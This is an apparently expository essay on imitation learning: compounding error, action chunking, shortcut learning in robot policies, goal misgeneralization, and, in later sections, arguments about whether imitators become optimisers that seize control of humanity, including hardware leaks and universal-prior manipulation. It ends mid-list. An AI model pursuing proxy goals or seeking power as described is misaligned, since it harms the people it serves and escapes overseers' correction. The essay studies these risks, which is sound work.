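A skilled, steady demonstrator can produce an unsteady imitator because the demonstrator's runs stay within a narrow range of states and contain little evidence of how it would respond if pushed outside that range. The imitator has to guess, and if its guess is slightly wrong, its corrections can take it further from the demonstrations.

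Zhang and colleagues analyse two remedies, one of which changes the policy. In action chunking, the imitator looks at the current state, predicts a sequence of actions and carries them out without looking again (open-loop execution). During the chunk, the imitator's faulty corrections have no effect, and a system that is stable by itself closes the gap. They prove that long enough chunks prevent the error from growing exponentially in such systems. Action chunking wouldn't help with the broom, which falls if nobody reacts.

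The other remedy is to add random noise to the demonstrator's actions as they are carried out, so that the recordings include recoveries from small disturbances. The second theorem rules out every fix that leaves the demonstrations unchanged, so systems that need constant correction require some change to the demonstrations. Unlike DAgger, this method does not require the demonstrator to return for repeated rounds. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, sufficiently strong noise improved results about as much as more elaborate iterative methods. On a simulated humanoid, plain noise was more reliable than DAgger, which could suffer from the learned policy's poor runs.

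In these systems, the imitator stays close to the demonstrator only if the demonstrations are broader. Broader demonstrations may also help it learn the right goal, since random actions kept Suau and colleagues' agents from losing track of the correct goal in one of their mazes. But the kind of breadth matters. Nudging the delivery robot's wheels would teach it a lot about door frames without teaching it who sits behind the blue door.

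### Drift or missing memory?

Robot engineers had widely adopted chunking before this theory, and the usual explanation was that it limits compounding error. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) tested that explanation against another, that chunking helps because human demonstrators act on things they remember. A person who pauses before inserting a part knows how long the pause has lasted. A policy that sees only the last two camera frames can't tell, but if it commits to a long sequence of actions, it will at least get past the pause.

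The policies took two frames as input, predicted 15 actions and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before taking a new observation. On four simulated tasks, policies trained on human demonstrations did best when they carried out an intermediate number of actions between observations. When the researchers replaced the humans with programs that acted only on information the policy also had, the policies did best with a new observation after every action. In a task where the robot attaches a leg to a table, the researchers added hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the program's behaviour, and policies again did best with longer sequences of actions between observations.

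They used the same furniture task to measure the role of compounding error. If long action sequences help mainly by limiting drift, reducing drift by other means should make them unnecessary. With only 100 demonstrations from the program without hidden behaviour, the policy did best when it carried out four actions at a time, which suggests that compounding error was a real problem. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 changed the best sequence length only slightly. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, each adding 40 corrections to failed runs, also changed it slightly for policies trained on that program, but not noticeably for policies trained on the program with hidden pauses.

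Giving the policy more memory had a larger effect. With 1,000 demonstrations that included the hidden behaviour, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in 93.2% of runs. The best two-frame policy carried out six actions at a time and succeeded in 90.6%. In two physical tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a tight bag, the best number of actions to carry out at a time fell from eight to two when the policy saw eight frames instead of two. The physical results are based on 20 trials per setting.

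The experiments measure how many actions a policy should carry out before taking a new observation, which is only an indirect sign of drift, and the comparison with compounding error comes from a single task. They therefore don't show that compounding error is negligible. Zhang and colleagues had found that long sequences still helped on a different task even though the demonstrator used no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the smaller training set may explain this. They also note that the demonstrator in that experiment succeeded only about 70% of the time, and that removing its failures from the data could have introduced a hidden dependence on the past.

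An imitator can look close to the demonstrations frame by frame and still be far from them over a whole run. One robot would hover near a table leg and repeat a reasonable approach until time ran out. No demonstrator ever produced such a run, though any two of its frames could have come from a demonstration. Bagnell reports something similar in a drone that learned to fly through forest. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. A longer memory helps, but it also gives the imitator more chances to rely on the wrong cue.

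Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, bound how far an imitator drifts when it has less information than its teacher. The teacher is a program that sees the complete state of a simulator, and the student learns to copy the teacher from images alone. The error at each step is 1 minus the probability of the most likely true state given everything the student has seen, averaged over runs. They prove that the total variation distance between the teacher's runs and those of an ideal student is at most twice the sum of these errors over all steps. If the error is 0.001 per step, the limit is 20% for a run of 100 steps and 100% for a run of 500. The bound for a real student has another term for its imperfect guesses about the state, which can occur, for example, because it keeps only the last few images.

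More demonstrations reduce the error that comes from limited data, but not the error that even an ideal student would make because it cannot see everything the teacher sees. This mismatch adds a term to the bound at every step, so the bound can still grow with the length of the run when data are plentiful. The bound is only an upper limit, and some runs will drift much less.

In Song and colleagues' theoretical model, copying the teacher is competitive with reward training when the simulator is deterministic, but randomness can cause errors that no student can remove. In their experiments with a simulated walker, dog and humanoid, students likewise became less competitive as motor noise increased. Training the teacher with extra motor noise sometimes produced a better student. They also note that copying fails when the student needs to gather information, because a teacher that already sees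 everything never has to look for it. For example, a courier who knows where everyone sits would never show a robot how to consult the office directory.

### Language models that read their own errors

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a control problem. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the environment only appends that token to the text. The model's own choices therefore determine every situation after the user's prompt. If an agent also runs programs or searches the web, the results become part of the text too.

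Learning to predict human text is in some ways a favourable case, because the actions are discrete and training minimises log-probability loss. But realizability is doubtful, since human writers draw on knowledge and intentions that their text does not reveal.

Sinha et al. (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that language models make more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes are in the context, although models that reason at length before answering largely avoid this. Suppose a hypothetical model errs on 0.1% of steps while its context contains no errors and on 1% once it contains one. Over 100 steps, it would make about 0.14 errors on average, compared with 0.10 if its error rate had stayed at 0.1%. Over 1,000 steps, it would make about 4.3, compared with 1.

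A model that makes more mistakes after its earlier ones may still be imitating correctly in a narrow sense. A text that already contains several mistakes probably has a careless author, so an accurate predictor would predict more mistakes. The model would then be imitating a careless author instead of the careful demonstrator its makers had in mind.

### Conditions for staying close

With discrete actions, the premise is well supported if the imitator trains on enough complete runs, sees everything the demonstrator acted on, uses the same rule at every step, and can represent the demonstrator's policy. δ_pol can then be small even for very long runs. If the imitator cannot represent the demonstrator's policy, the general limit is Tε, so the premise is safe only for runs much shorter than 1/ε steps. With continuous actions, how close the imitator stays to the demonstrations depends on how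 stable the system is, and if the system needs constant correction, flawless demonstrations may not be enough. Comparing the imitator's own complete runs with the demonstrator's tests the premise better than measuring error on held-out demonstrations.

The theorems on cost hold for any cost between 0 and 1 per step, including one that measures the harm from misdelivered parcels. They therefore limit the damage from a wrong goal as well as from clumsiness, as long as the environment does not change. But they cannot be used to tell which goal a robot has learned. In the courier's old building, every bound on extra cost can be zero both for a robot that heads for the red door and for one that looks for the addressee.

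## Unintended goals learned from correct demonstrations

An agent that imitates a courier can learn the wrong thing even if the courier never makes a mistake. When it fails in a new situation, it may be competently pursuing a wrong goal, replaying a memorised movement, or unable to handle the situation. All three lower the success rate, but only the first is goal misgeneralization. It also matters whether the shift was policy-induced or environmental.

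### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, so it fails to brake when a pedestrian steps out and the light is still off. An identical network trained with the dashboard masked drives well because it has to use the view of the road.

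The network can easily learn to copy the brake light because the light nearly always matches what the driver is doing. Suppose each stop lasts 40 frames, there is one stop every 1,000 frames, and the light shows what the driver did one frame earlier. A network that copies the light is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, an error rate of 0.2%. But when this network has control, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after the brake has been pressed.

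This shift is policy-induced, because the road and the light are the same as before and only the driver has changed. The failure looks like lost competence, since it is hard to name a goal that never braking would serve. It is still a problem for the claim that imitators stay close to the demonstrations, because the car departs from them by relying on the wrong cue.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Policies given this input needed many more demonstrations to match the performance of policies without it, or never matched it. In Pong, the policies given the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse.

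They also cite driving results by Wang et al., in which adding the car's own recent path as an input lowered a network's perplexity on held-out demonstrations, a measure of prediction error, from 0.989 to 0.834. When driving, the network with this input covered about half the distance of the one without it and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though the number of collisions varied a lot. The past path contains useful information, but it also reveals what the driver was just doing, and predicting that the driver will keep doing it is usually correct.

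Their remedy treats each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the n inputs as a hypothesis about what causes the demonstrator's actions. They train a single network with randomly chosen inputs switched off, so that it learns to act from any subset. They then look for the right subset, either by asking the demonstrator about situations where the policies' actions differ most, or by running the policies and comparing their total rewards. A simple model scores each input separately, so the search does not have to try all 2ⁿ subsets.

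Comparing rewards identified the true causes in both control tasks within tens of runs. Asking the demonstrator also worked in those tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds in one task and tens of thousands in the other to earn similar rewards. In the Atari games, only comparing rewards helped. Both methods depend on information that the recordings lack. They also need inputs that correspond to separate features of the world, and de Haan and colleagues tested them only in synthetic settings.

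### Following the camera instead of the instruction

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Many of these models learn from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a coke can instead. The two tasks come from different parts of the collection, and Xing and colleagues conclude that the policies relied more on the scene's appearance than on the instruction, which they call shortcut learning.

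The researchers then produced the same failure on a real robot arm using π0, Physical Intelligence's pretrained vision-language-action model. Every demonstration had a tissue bag and a snack bag on the table. The left camera filmed 20 demonstrations in which the instruction was always to put the tissue bag on the plate, and the right camera filmed 20 in which it was always to put the snack bag there. When the researchers swapped the cameras, the policy tended to ignore the instruction and move the bag that had been paired with that camera in the demonstrations. It successfully followed the instruction in only 20% of trials.

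Every demonstration was correct, but each was consistent with both "do what the instruction says" and "do what goes with this camera". In the earlier bound on exposure, p is therefore zero. The shift is environmental because a human operator would have faced the same new pairing of camera and instruction, though the operator would have followed the instruction.

### Why pooled data sets create false correlations

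Xing and colleagues give a formula for how strongly camera viewpoint and instruction are correlated in data pooled from two equally large sub-datasets. The formula assumes that the sub-datasets share no instructions or viewpoints, and that viewpoint and instruction are independent within each sub-dataset.

The formula measures information in bits. The entropy H of a quantity is 0 bits if it always has the same value, 1 bit if it has two equally likely values, and 9 bits if it has 512. The mutual information between two quantities is the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other.

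1. Identifying a recording's instruction means identifying its sub-dataset, which takes 1 bit, and then the instruction within that sub-dataset. The entropy of the instruction is therefore 1 plus the average of its entropies in the two sub-datasets. The same holds for the viewpoint.
2. Let C be the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, two for the instruction and two for the viewpoint. The total entropy of instruction and viewpoint is then 2 + C/2.
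3. The viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset the recording belongs to and nothing else about the instruction, so the mutual information is exactly 1 bit.
4. Dividing twice the mutual information by the total entropy gives a score between 0 and 1:

correlation = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

If each sub-dataset has one instruction and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. With two equally likely instructions and two equally likely viewpoints in each, C is 4 and the correlation is 0.5. For the correlation to fall to 0.1, C must be 36, which takes 512 equally likely instructions and 512 equally likely viewpoints in each sub-dataset.

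The falling score can overstate the improvement. The viewpoint gives 1 bit of information about the instruction in all three cases, so it always rules out half the candidates. When C is 0, one candidate remains, and the policy need not read the instruction. When C is 36, 512 remain, and the policy must read the instruction to reach a low loss. Diversity within the sub-datasets therefore makes the false cue a smaller share of the information needed to identify the instruction, but does not remove it.

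Overlap between the sub-datasets can remove the correlation between instruction and viewpoint. Xing and colleagues also prove an upper bound on this correlation. The bound falls to zero when the two sub-datasets share all their instructions and viewpoints, but it requires the shared values to be equally common in both. Suppose both sub-datasets contain the same two instructions and the same two viewpoints, but the first uses instruction 1 in 99% of recordings and, independently, viewpoint 1 in 99%, while the second uses each in only 1%. The bound is then zero, but the true correlation score is about 0.86.

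Open X-Embodiment falls far short of both remedies. Most of its sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of its 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset.

The formula does not explain why a policy would prefer the camera to the instruction when both predict the action, so Xing and colleagues also analyse a linear model whose weights start at zero. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to the covariance between its input and the action. If the two sub-datasets are moved ten times further apart on one input, that step changes the input's weight about ten times as much. In Open X-Embodiment, the images differ a lot between sub-datasets, while the instructions are fairly similar. If large networks behave like the linear model, they will learn the visual cue first.

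### Breaking the correlation

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm has to put a bowl on a red plate. The bowl's starting place and the instruction vary together. In training, the researchers showed one group of starting places only from one range of camera angles and another group only from a second range. They swapped the ranges for the test. As the theory predicts, three policies went from no successes to some when the researchers widened the range of angles within each group or moved the two ranges closer together. The policies stopped relying on the camera angle before they became good at the instructed task. Adding more starting places also helped, except for a policy that received no written instructions.

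More variety could also do harm. The researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, which split the data into ten separate pieces. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, then dropped to zero on new pairings of task and viewpoint.

On the real arm, the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras. They did not need to demonstrate moving either bag under the other camera. Success on the swapped pairings rose from 20% to 75%. Human raters scored how much the policy relied on the camera's position, from 0 for no sign of it to 1 for clear shortcuts in every trial. This score fell from 0.6 to 0. Generating artificial images of each demonstration from the other camera's position also helped, with 55% success and a score of 0.15.

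If lighting always differs between the red-door runs and the blue-door runs, a few deliveries to a green door under both kinds of lighting might teach the delivery robot that lighting does not matter, but the courier first has to suspect that the robot is relying on it. Xing and colleagues did not identify the specific false cues that policies learn from the full Open X-Embodiment dataset, and they list this as future work.

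### A wrong goal or a memorised movement

When the arm picks up the wrong bag, it could be aiming for that bag or repeating a movement that used to end in that spot. The best-known evidence for a wrong goal comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers tried hard to rule out other explanations.

In CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end during training, then introduced an environmental shift by moving it. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It could not have got through levels it had never seen by memorising a sequence of moves.

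The agent's goal was still unclear, because the end of the level also has a wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so its goal was closer to "go right" than to "reach the wall". In the same training run, the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, learned a different proxy. It gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

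Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In later maze experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed similar variation in between 1% and 10% of training levels. Other researchers have used CoinRun to study agents that can ask a mentor for help.

Langosco and colleagues also ran a two-part test of their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on a policy that had learned to walk from a fixed start to a fixed target in a small grid.

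1. Move the target. A policy that walks to the old location has failed to learn the intended goal, but it may be pursuing the location or repeating its steps.
2. Move the start. A policy that is pursuing the location finds a new route to it. A policy that has memorised its steps gets lost.

They then applied the definition's two explanations to each path. For the explanation that the policy has a target, they averaged over every possible target square. For the explanation that it follows a fixed rule, they averaged over every rule that assigns a move to each square. The target explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for the policy that reliably walked to the old location and 0.07 for the policy with memorised steps. These averages quickly become impossible to compute in larger worlds, but experimenters can still change the starting square and observe where the policy goes.

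The LIBERO experiment unintentionally provides part of such a test. Xing and colleagues had removed the second bowl from each scene, so a policy with the goal "fetch the bowl" would have succeeded with any camera view. A policy that used the camera view to decide where to reach went to a place with no bowl. It had learned either to reach that place or to make that movement, and a score based on where the gripper goes can't distinguish the two.

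Another of their experiments comes closer to showing a wrong goal. They trained π0 to move a banana in one setting and a watermelon in another, placing the fruit in either of two positions so that a single fixed movement would not work. When both fruits were on the table and the settings were swapped, the policy usually went for the fruit it had been trained to move in that setting, and its score for following this shortcut was 0.8. Digitally swapping the fruits between the training scenes reduced the score to about a quarter.

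A simple follow-up for the bags would be to keep the misleading camera and move the wrong bag across the table. If the gripper followed the bag, the policy would have the wrong goal. If the gripper closed where the bag used to be, the policy would have memorised a location or movement.

### Inside the policies

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) repeated the LIBERO test with policies built on different vision-language models, the pretrained networks that process the images and text. Policies trained on the same data behaved very differently, so the data alone do not determine whether a policy follows a false cue. A stronger vision-language model did not guarantee a more robust policy.

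The researchers blocked one source of information at a time in each layer and measured whether the internal representation of the action moved closer to the one for the instructed task or the one for the task that matched the camera. In the early layers, images moved the representation towards the task that matched the camera. In some models, the instruction moved it back in later layers, but in the models most prone to shortcuts, the instruction's effect was weak or in the wrong direction.

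Mechanistic studies by Swann et al. and Grant et al. found that the instruction has little effect on behaviour when the image already determines it, and that some internal features correspond to memorised trajectories. Gerigk and colleagues suggest that a policy may be blending stored movements that it retrieves according to how the scene looks. If so, many of these failures are poor examples of goal misgeneralization, though the robot still goes to the wrong object.

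The proposed repair, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that predicts from the image features which task a demonstration belongs to. Training improves the classifier while changing the image features to make it fail. Because these features keep changing, the instruction becomes a more stable signal of the task than they are. The results below are averages over three training runs at the largest difference in camera angle. A trial counts as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the other task's bowl position.

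| Policy | Success on swapped pairings, before → after | Shortcut rate, before → after | Success on familiar pairings, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |

The unrepaired SmolVLA failed nine times out of ten without ever going to the wrong bowl position, which suggests lost competence. Judged by success rate alone, it would have been grouped with π0. The repair of π0.5 worked in two training runs, but in the third the policy still took the shortcut about 90% of the time, a difference that the average does not show.

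On a real robot, the researchers paired each instruction with a cup colour and a background. One SmolVLA variant followed these cues in every swapped trial before the repair and succeeded in every one after it. This result comes from one trained policy and 40 swapped trials.

After the repair, a newly trained classifier could still predict the task from the image features. The policy still encoded the false cue but no longer relied on it. Penalising attention to the image was much less effective for π0, which still took the shortcut 68% of the time.

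The repair is hard to tune without knowing which cue is false. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of the extra training signal partly by looking at success on the swapped pairings, which an engineer who does not know the false cue cannot create. They say that choosing the strength from familiar pairings alone is an open problem.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) build the engineer's knowledge into the data by making altered copies of recorded clips, for example with a different camera angle, background or image quality. One network learns to give all altered versions of a clip the same code, and another learns to encode the alteration. The policy then learns to predict the first network's code for the next few frames and bases its actions partly on that prediction.

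In their version of the LIBERO test, success on swapped pairings rose from 0 to 58%, and the shortcut score fell from 0.73 to 0.05. Predicting the future was not enough by itself, since a policy that predicted codes from an ordinary video network still had zero success and a shortcut score of 0.65. On a real robot, success rose from 29.7% to 80.2% and shortcuts disappeared, but a version that used a code for the present instead of the future did about as well. The gains seem to come from the instruction to ignore certain differences.

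Somebody has to list those differences. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaves out many possible false cues, such as the layout of objects or a demonstrator's style, and that a background can be irrelevant in one task and important in another. For the delivery robot, an engineer would have to know already that the colour of the door does not matter, because the recordings do not show this.

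### Reasons the imitator cannot see

Sometimes the false cue stands in for a real reason that the imitator cannot observe, like the parcel labels that the robot's camera could not see. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* gives the example of clinicians who respond partly to a patient's underlying condition, while the recorded data contain only imperfect measurements of it. A new hospital may use different devices or admit different patients, and either can change how the data relate to the clinicians' actions, so the shift is environmental.

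Suppose clinicians increase treatment for low blood pressure only if the patient's last lactate level was high. In the first hospital, 70% of patients with low blood pressure have high lactate. A behaviour cloner whose only input is blood pressure will learn to increase treatment whenever the pressure is low, which will match the clinicians' decisions for 70% of these patients. In a second hospital, where only 20% of patients with low blood pressure have high lactate, it will match the clinicians' decisions for 20%.

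The paper instead proposes targeting the action clinicians would most often take if blood pressure were low in a patient drawn from the whole population, regardless of what usually accompanies low pressure. Because only 40% of all patients have high lactate, that action is to leave treatment unchanged. This policy agrees with the clinicians on only 30% of low-pressure patients in the first hospital but 80% in the second. Ignoring the correlation between low pressure and high lactate makes the policy robust, but it lowers agreement with clinicians wherever that correlation still holds.

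Estimating this target from recordings requires two imperfect signs of the hidden condition: the previous observed state and a noisy measurement. The method, CausIL, takes recordings that share a current state and groups them by their previous state. It then looks for weights that make the groups' combined measurements match the distribution in the whole population. Under the paper's assumptions, the hidden condition then matches its population distribution too, and applying the same weights to the groups' actions gives the target. The two signs must be informative enough to distinguish all the values of the hidden condition.

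The test on intensive-care data used real vital signs but simulated treatment decisions, because the data set does not record what clinicians did. CausIL made fewer errors than behaviour cloning when the patient population or the measurements changed. An error means disagreement with the simulated clinician, so it could reflect either a wrong goal or poor skill. Unlike the remedy of de Haan and colleagues, CausIL needs neither a reward nor further questions to the demonstrator. However, some of its assumptions about the hidden condition cannot be checked against the recordings.

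### Unseen game levels

Adding rewards to the recordings would not necessarily help with behaviour cloning's trouble with false cues. Offline reinforcement learning tries to find a better policy from a fixed set of recordings and the rewards earned in them, without acting in the world. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) compared it with behaviour cloning on 16 video games, using recordings from 200 levels of each game and testing on new levels.

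Behaviour cloning did better than three offline reinforcement learning methods on both familiar and new levels. It still did better when half the recordings came from a player half as good as the expert. On a single level with such mixed recordings, offline reinforcement learning generally matched or beat behaviour cloning, so the advantage came from having many levels. An agent that learned by playing did better than all of these methods.

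The new levels are an environment shift, but average scores do not show why agents fail in them. Mediratta and colleagues note that existing methods typically struggle to solve even the training levels, which suggests that much of the gap is lost competence. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether imitators learn fewer wrong goals than reward-trained agents.

Offline reinforcement learning methods usually give low values to actions that the recordings do not contain, because nothing shows how those actions would turn out. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the weakness of these methods comes from doing this unevenly. Their example is a robot arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle around its target. The correct movement is the same from every position once the picture is rotated, but the recordings may include more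 alternative movements from one position than from another. The values then differ between positions only because the recordings do, and a network can learn that difference as if it were part of the task.

They prove, for infinitely wide networks and under strict conditions on the task, that even extremely low values do no harm if they respect the symmetry, but mildly lowered values that break it can cause failure in new positions. In experiments with ordinary networks, uneven values never generalized better than even ones, and did worse the lower they were. Behaviour cloning doesn't estimate values, so it avoids this problem, although uneven demonstrations can mislead it in other ways.

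Mediratta and colleagues also found that recordings from more levels improved every offline method's performance on new levels, while more recordings from the same levels did not help significantly. But the added levels have to vary the features that distinguish the intended goal from other goals. Langosco and colleagues' agent trained on many different CoinRun levels and still learned to run to the right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

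## Whether imitating a planner creates an optimiser with its own goal

A courier who finds the lift out of order thinks of the stairs, remembers that the trolley won't go up them, and phones the addressee instead. A robot that predicts such decisions well has probably learned something about planning, and it may have come to plan for itself. Training it to imitate the courier could then produce an inner optimiser whose objective may differ from the courier's.

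### The argument from good imitation

Cohen and Hutter argue in a November 2025 *AI Magazine* paper that this would probably not end in human extinction.

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who had such control would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
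4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

They think this shifts the burden of proof. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a person, so anyone who thinks it will become lethal has to defend every step in their account of how that would happen.

The argument applies the earlier bound on total variation distance, δ, to one event that never happens in the demonstrator's runs. A δ of one in a thousand is reassuring for a broken vase but not for extinction, and a much smaller δ is hard to establish by testing. An engineer needs about three million independent runs without an event to show with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than one run in a million. The argument therefore rests on a general expectation that advanced imitators will be good, even in circumstances unlike their data, rather than on a measured distance.

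The first two premises also differ in strength. The fact that nobody has seized control of humanity is weak evidence about what people would do if they could, because nobody has ever been able to. An imitator that worked a thousand times faster than its demonstrator might be able to, and the recordings would not show what a person would do in that position. The premise about extinction is better supported, since people's ordinary behaviour shows their attachment to their own lives and families. The argument is therefore better at ruling out extinction than at ruling out a grab for power.

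### Upstream and downstream

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, draws a distinction that helps to sort the six opposing arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer. An optimiser is downstream of the imitation if it optimises because it imitates someone who does. For example, the network plans because it models the courier, who plans. An optimiser is upstream of the imitation if its own optimisation produces the imitation. In this case, the optimiser has some goal and predicts what the courier would do because that serves the goal.

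More accurate imitation makes a downstream optimiser's planning more like the courier's. An upstream optimiser imitates accurately as a means to something else, so it could stop when circumstances change. When Christiano drew the distinction, the optimisation in language models seemed downstream to him, because it was much easier to get them to solve a problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by constructing a prediction task that required the solution.

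One reason to expect an upstream optimiser eventually is that a human brain takes a very long description, so a general reasoner that works out what a person would do might be a shorter program than a copy of the person's habits. But short programs can take a great deal of computation to run, and a trained network has a limited amount for each action. Nobody has identified the level of ability at which the advantage of a shorter program would outweigh the extra computation, and a real network could combine general reasoning with copied habits.

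### Copying the wrong planner

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a flexible model trained to copy human decisions, if it favours simple explanations, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, including planning. The approximation won't be exact, so the resulting downstream optimiser may plan towards dangerous aims. For example, a person might plan over a limited number of steps, while the imitator infers the same kind of planning without the limit.

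Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument in these premises:

1. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would".
2. The imitator will probably find that some of the recorded actions are most simply described as optimal for X.
3. In similar contexts it will then pursue X optimally and not as a human would.
4. The optimal way to accomplish X typically involves taking control of humanity, to direct all resources towards X.

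They reject the middle two. Even a person who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper does not try to take over the world to make sure the paper is good. No recorded action fits that kind of optimality, so the data are strong evidence against it. A model that used human planning in most contexts and optimal planning in a few would also be an oddly complicated explanation of the whole data set.

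Data can quickly overcome a preference for simplicity, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the description of the unlimited planner is 100 bits shorter than that of the human one, so that a standard weighting favours it by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 before any data is seen. Suppose also that wherever the two planners disagree, the human planner gives the courier's actual choice a probability of 0.9 and the unlimited planner gives it 0.1. Each such decision shifts the odds toward the human planner by a factor of nine, so 32 of them are enough to overcome the initial odds. A planner that would seize the building to guarantee a delivery disagrees with the courier almost constantly, so a few minutes of recording would rule it out.

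This calculation does not rule out a planner whose actions always match the courier's in the recordings. Suppose the courier thinks only about the parcel in hand, while the robot has learned to plan for the whole afternoon. If every recording ends after one parcel, both approaches lead to the same actions in the recordings. In use, the robot might wedge open a fire door because it will be coming back. Krueger's bounded-horizon example still applies in this milder form, as an ordinary proxy goal. Krueger was also unsure how much the issue matters, noting that the imitator's mistakes could be harmless and that designers could restrict the models to exclude planning.

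Neural networks do not weigh all hypotheses at once as the calculation assumes. A network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits and shortcuts of human planning, and would then plan too ambitiously for part of training. While training consists only of predicting recorded actions, nobody carries out those plans. The danger would be greater if engineers let a half-trained imitator act to collect more data, as in DAgger.

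### Planning as a component

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a shorter argument in a 2023 tweet that if an imitator can simulate humans reasoning from ends to means, the ability to reason that way exists somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter add what they take to be his intended conclusion, that the reasoning component will discover that control over humans serves its ends and will act accordingly.

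There are two objections to the claim that imitating a planner creates an optimiser with its own goal. First, predicting people requires the rather lazy planning that people do, not planning that considers every resource in the universe. Second, a planning component is a function that takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and outputs a plan. If it works out which emails would get a computer factory built, the factory won't be built unless something sends the emails.

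The second objection rules out the idea that a component could simply break out, but an imitator that acts does have something that carries out its output. When the delivery robot simulates the courier choosing a route, its motors follow that route. The outcome then depends on which goal the network supplies to the planning component. A network could learn the courier's way of planning perfectly but supply "the red door" where the courier had in mind "the addressee". It would then be an inner optimiser with a proxy goal, even though no component had broken out.

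Gwern Branwen's argument, from a 2022 short story, also concerns a downstream optimiser. An imitator of human text comes to treat its own recent outputs as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, predicts how the story continues, and so behaves like that AI. Branwen considers this plausible enough to discuss but not likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator should normally favour the true hypothesis, that people on Earth wrote the text. They add that if somebody deliberately starts such a story, the imitator will continue it as a human author would, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. This reply works less well for smaller harms, because many authors can write a convincing fraudulent email, and an imitator connected to an email account could send it.

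### A process that directs attention

Yudkowsky's older argument is about an upstream optimiser. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, was answering people who proposed an AI that would only answer questions and so would need no goals. He objected that such a system needs goals in order to decide how to think, because it has to choose what to learn and which problem-solving strategies to use. Cohen and Hutter adapt this to imitation:

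1. To imitate a person is to predict what the person would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention.
3. Those decisions serve a goal, accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are easiest to achieve after taking complete control of humanity.
5. The process that directs attention will recognise this and take control.

Accurately predicting the next action is a short-term goal, which already makes world conquest an unlikely means to it. Their main reply concerns what the process would have to believe about the effects of its choices. In the simpler of two models, a choice affects only the current computation, which ends when the prediction comes out. In the more complex one, the computation also runs on a machine on Earth, so a choice might affect the outside world through a hardware leak. Engineers build computers to prevent such leaks, so both models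 fit everything the process has observed.

The process may have a detailed description of Earth that includes the computer, but the complex model needs more. To compare its options, the process must predict the effects of choices it will not make, and a description of Earth contains only what actually happens. The complex model would need an extra rule for changing the state of one particular computer according to each option. Since this rule has never improved a prediction, Cohen and Hutter expect the process to use the simpler model, in which no choice leads to control over anything outside the computation.

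This seems right for a network that computes each prediction in isolation. It is less convincing for a system that searches the web or runs programs while producing its answer. Such a system receives the effects of its choices as input before the answer is complete, and a model of those effects would help it predict.

### Beings inside the hypotheses

Christiano's own argument concerns an idealised predictor. The predictor assigns every computer program that could have produced its observations a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. This weighting is called the universal prior or Solomonoff prior. The argument has the following steps.

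1. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of them.
2. Some of these beings want to influence other universes, and realise that predictors elsewhere may be running programs that contain them.
3. They therefore broadcast data that match what an important predictor has observed.
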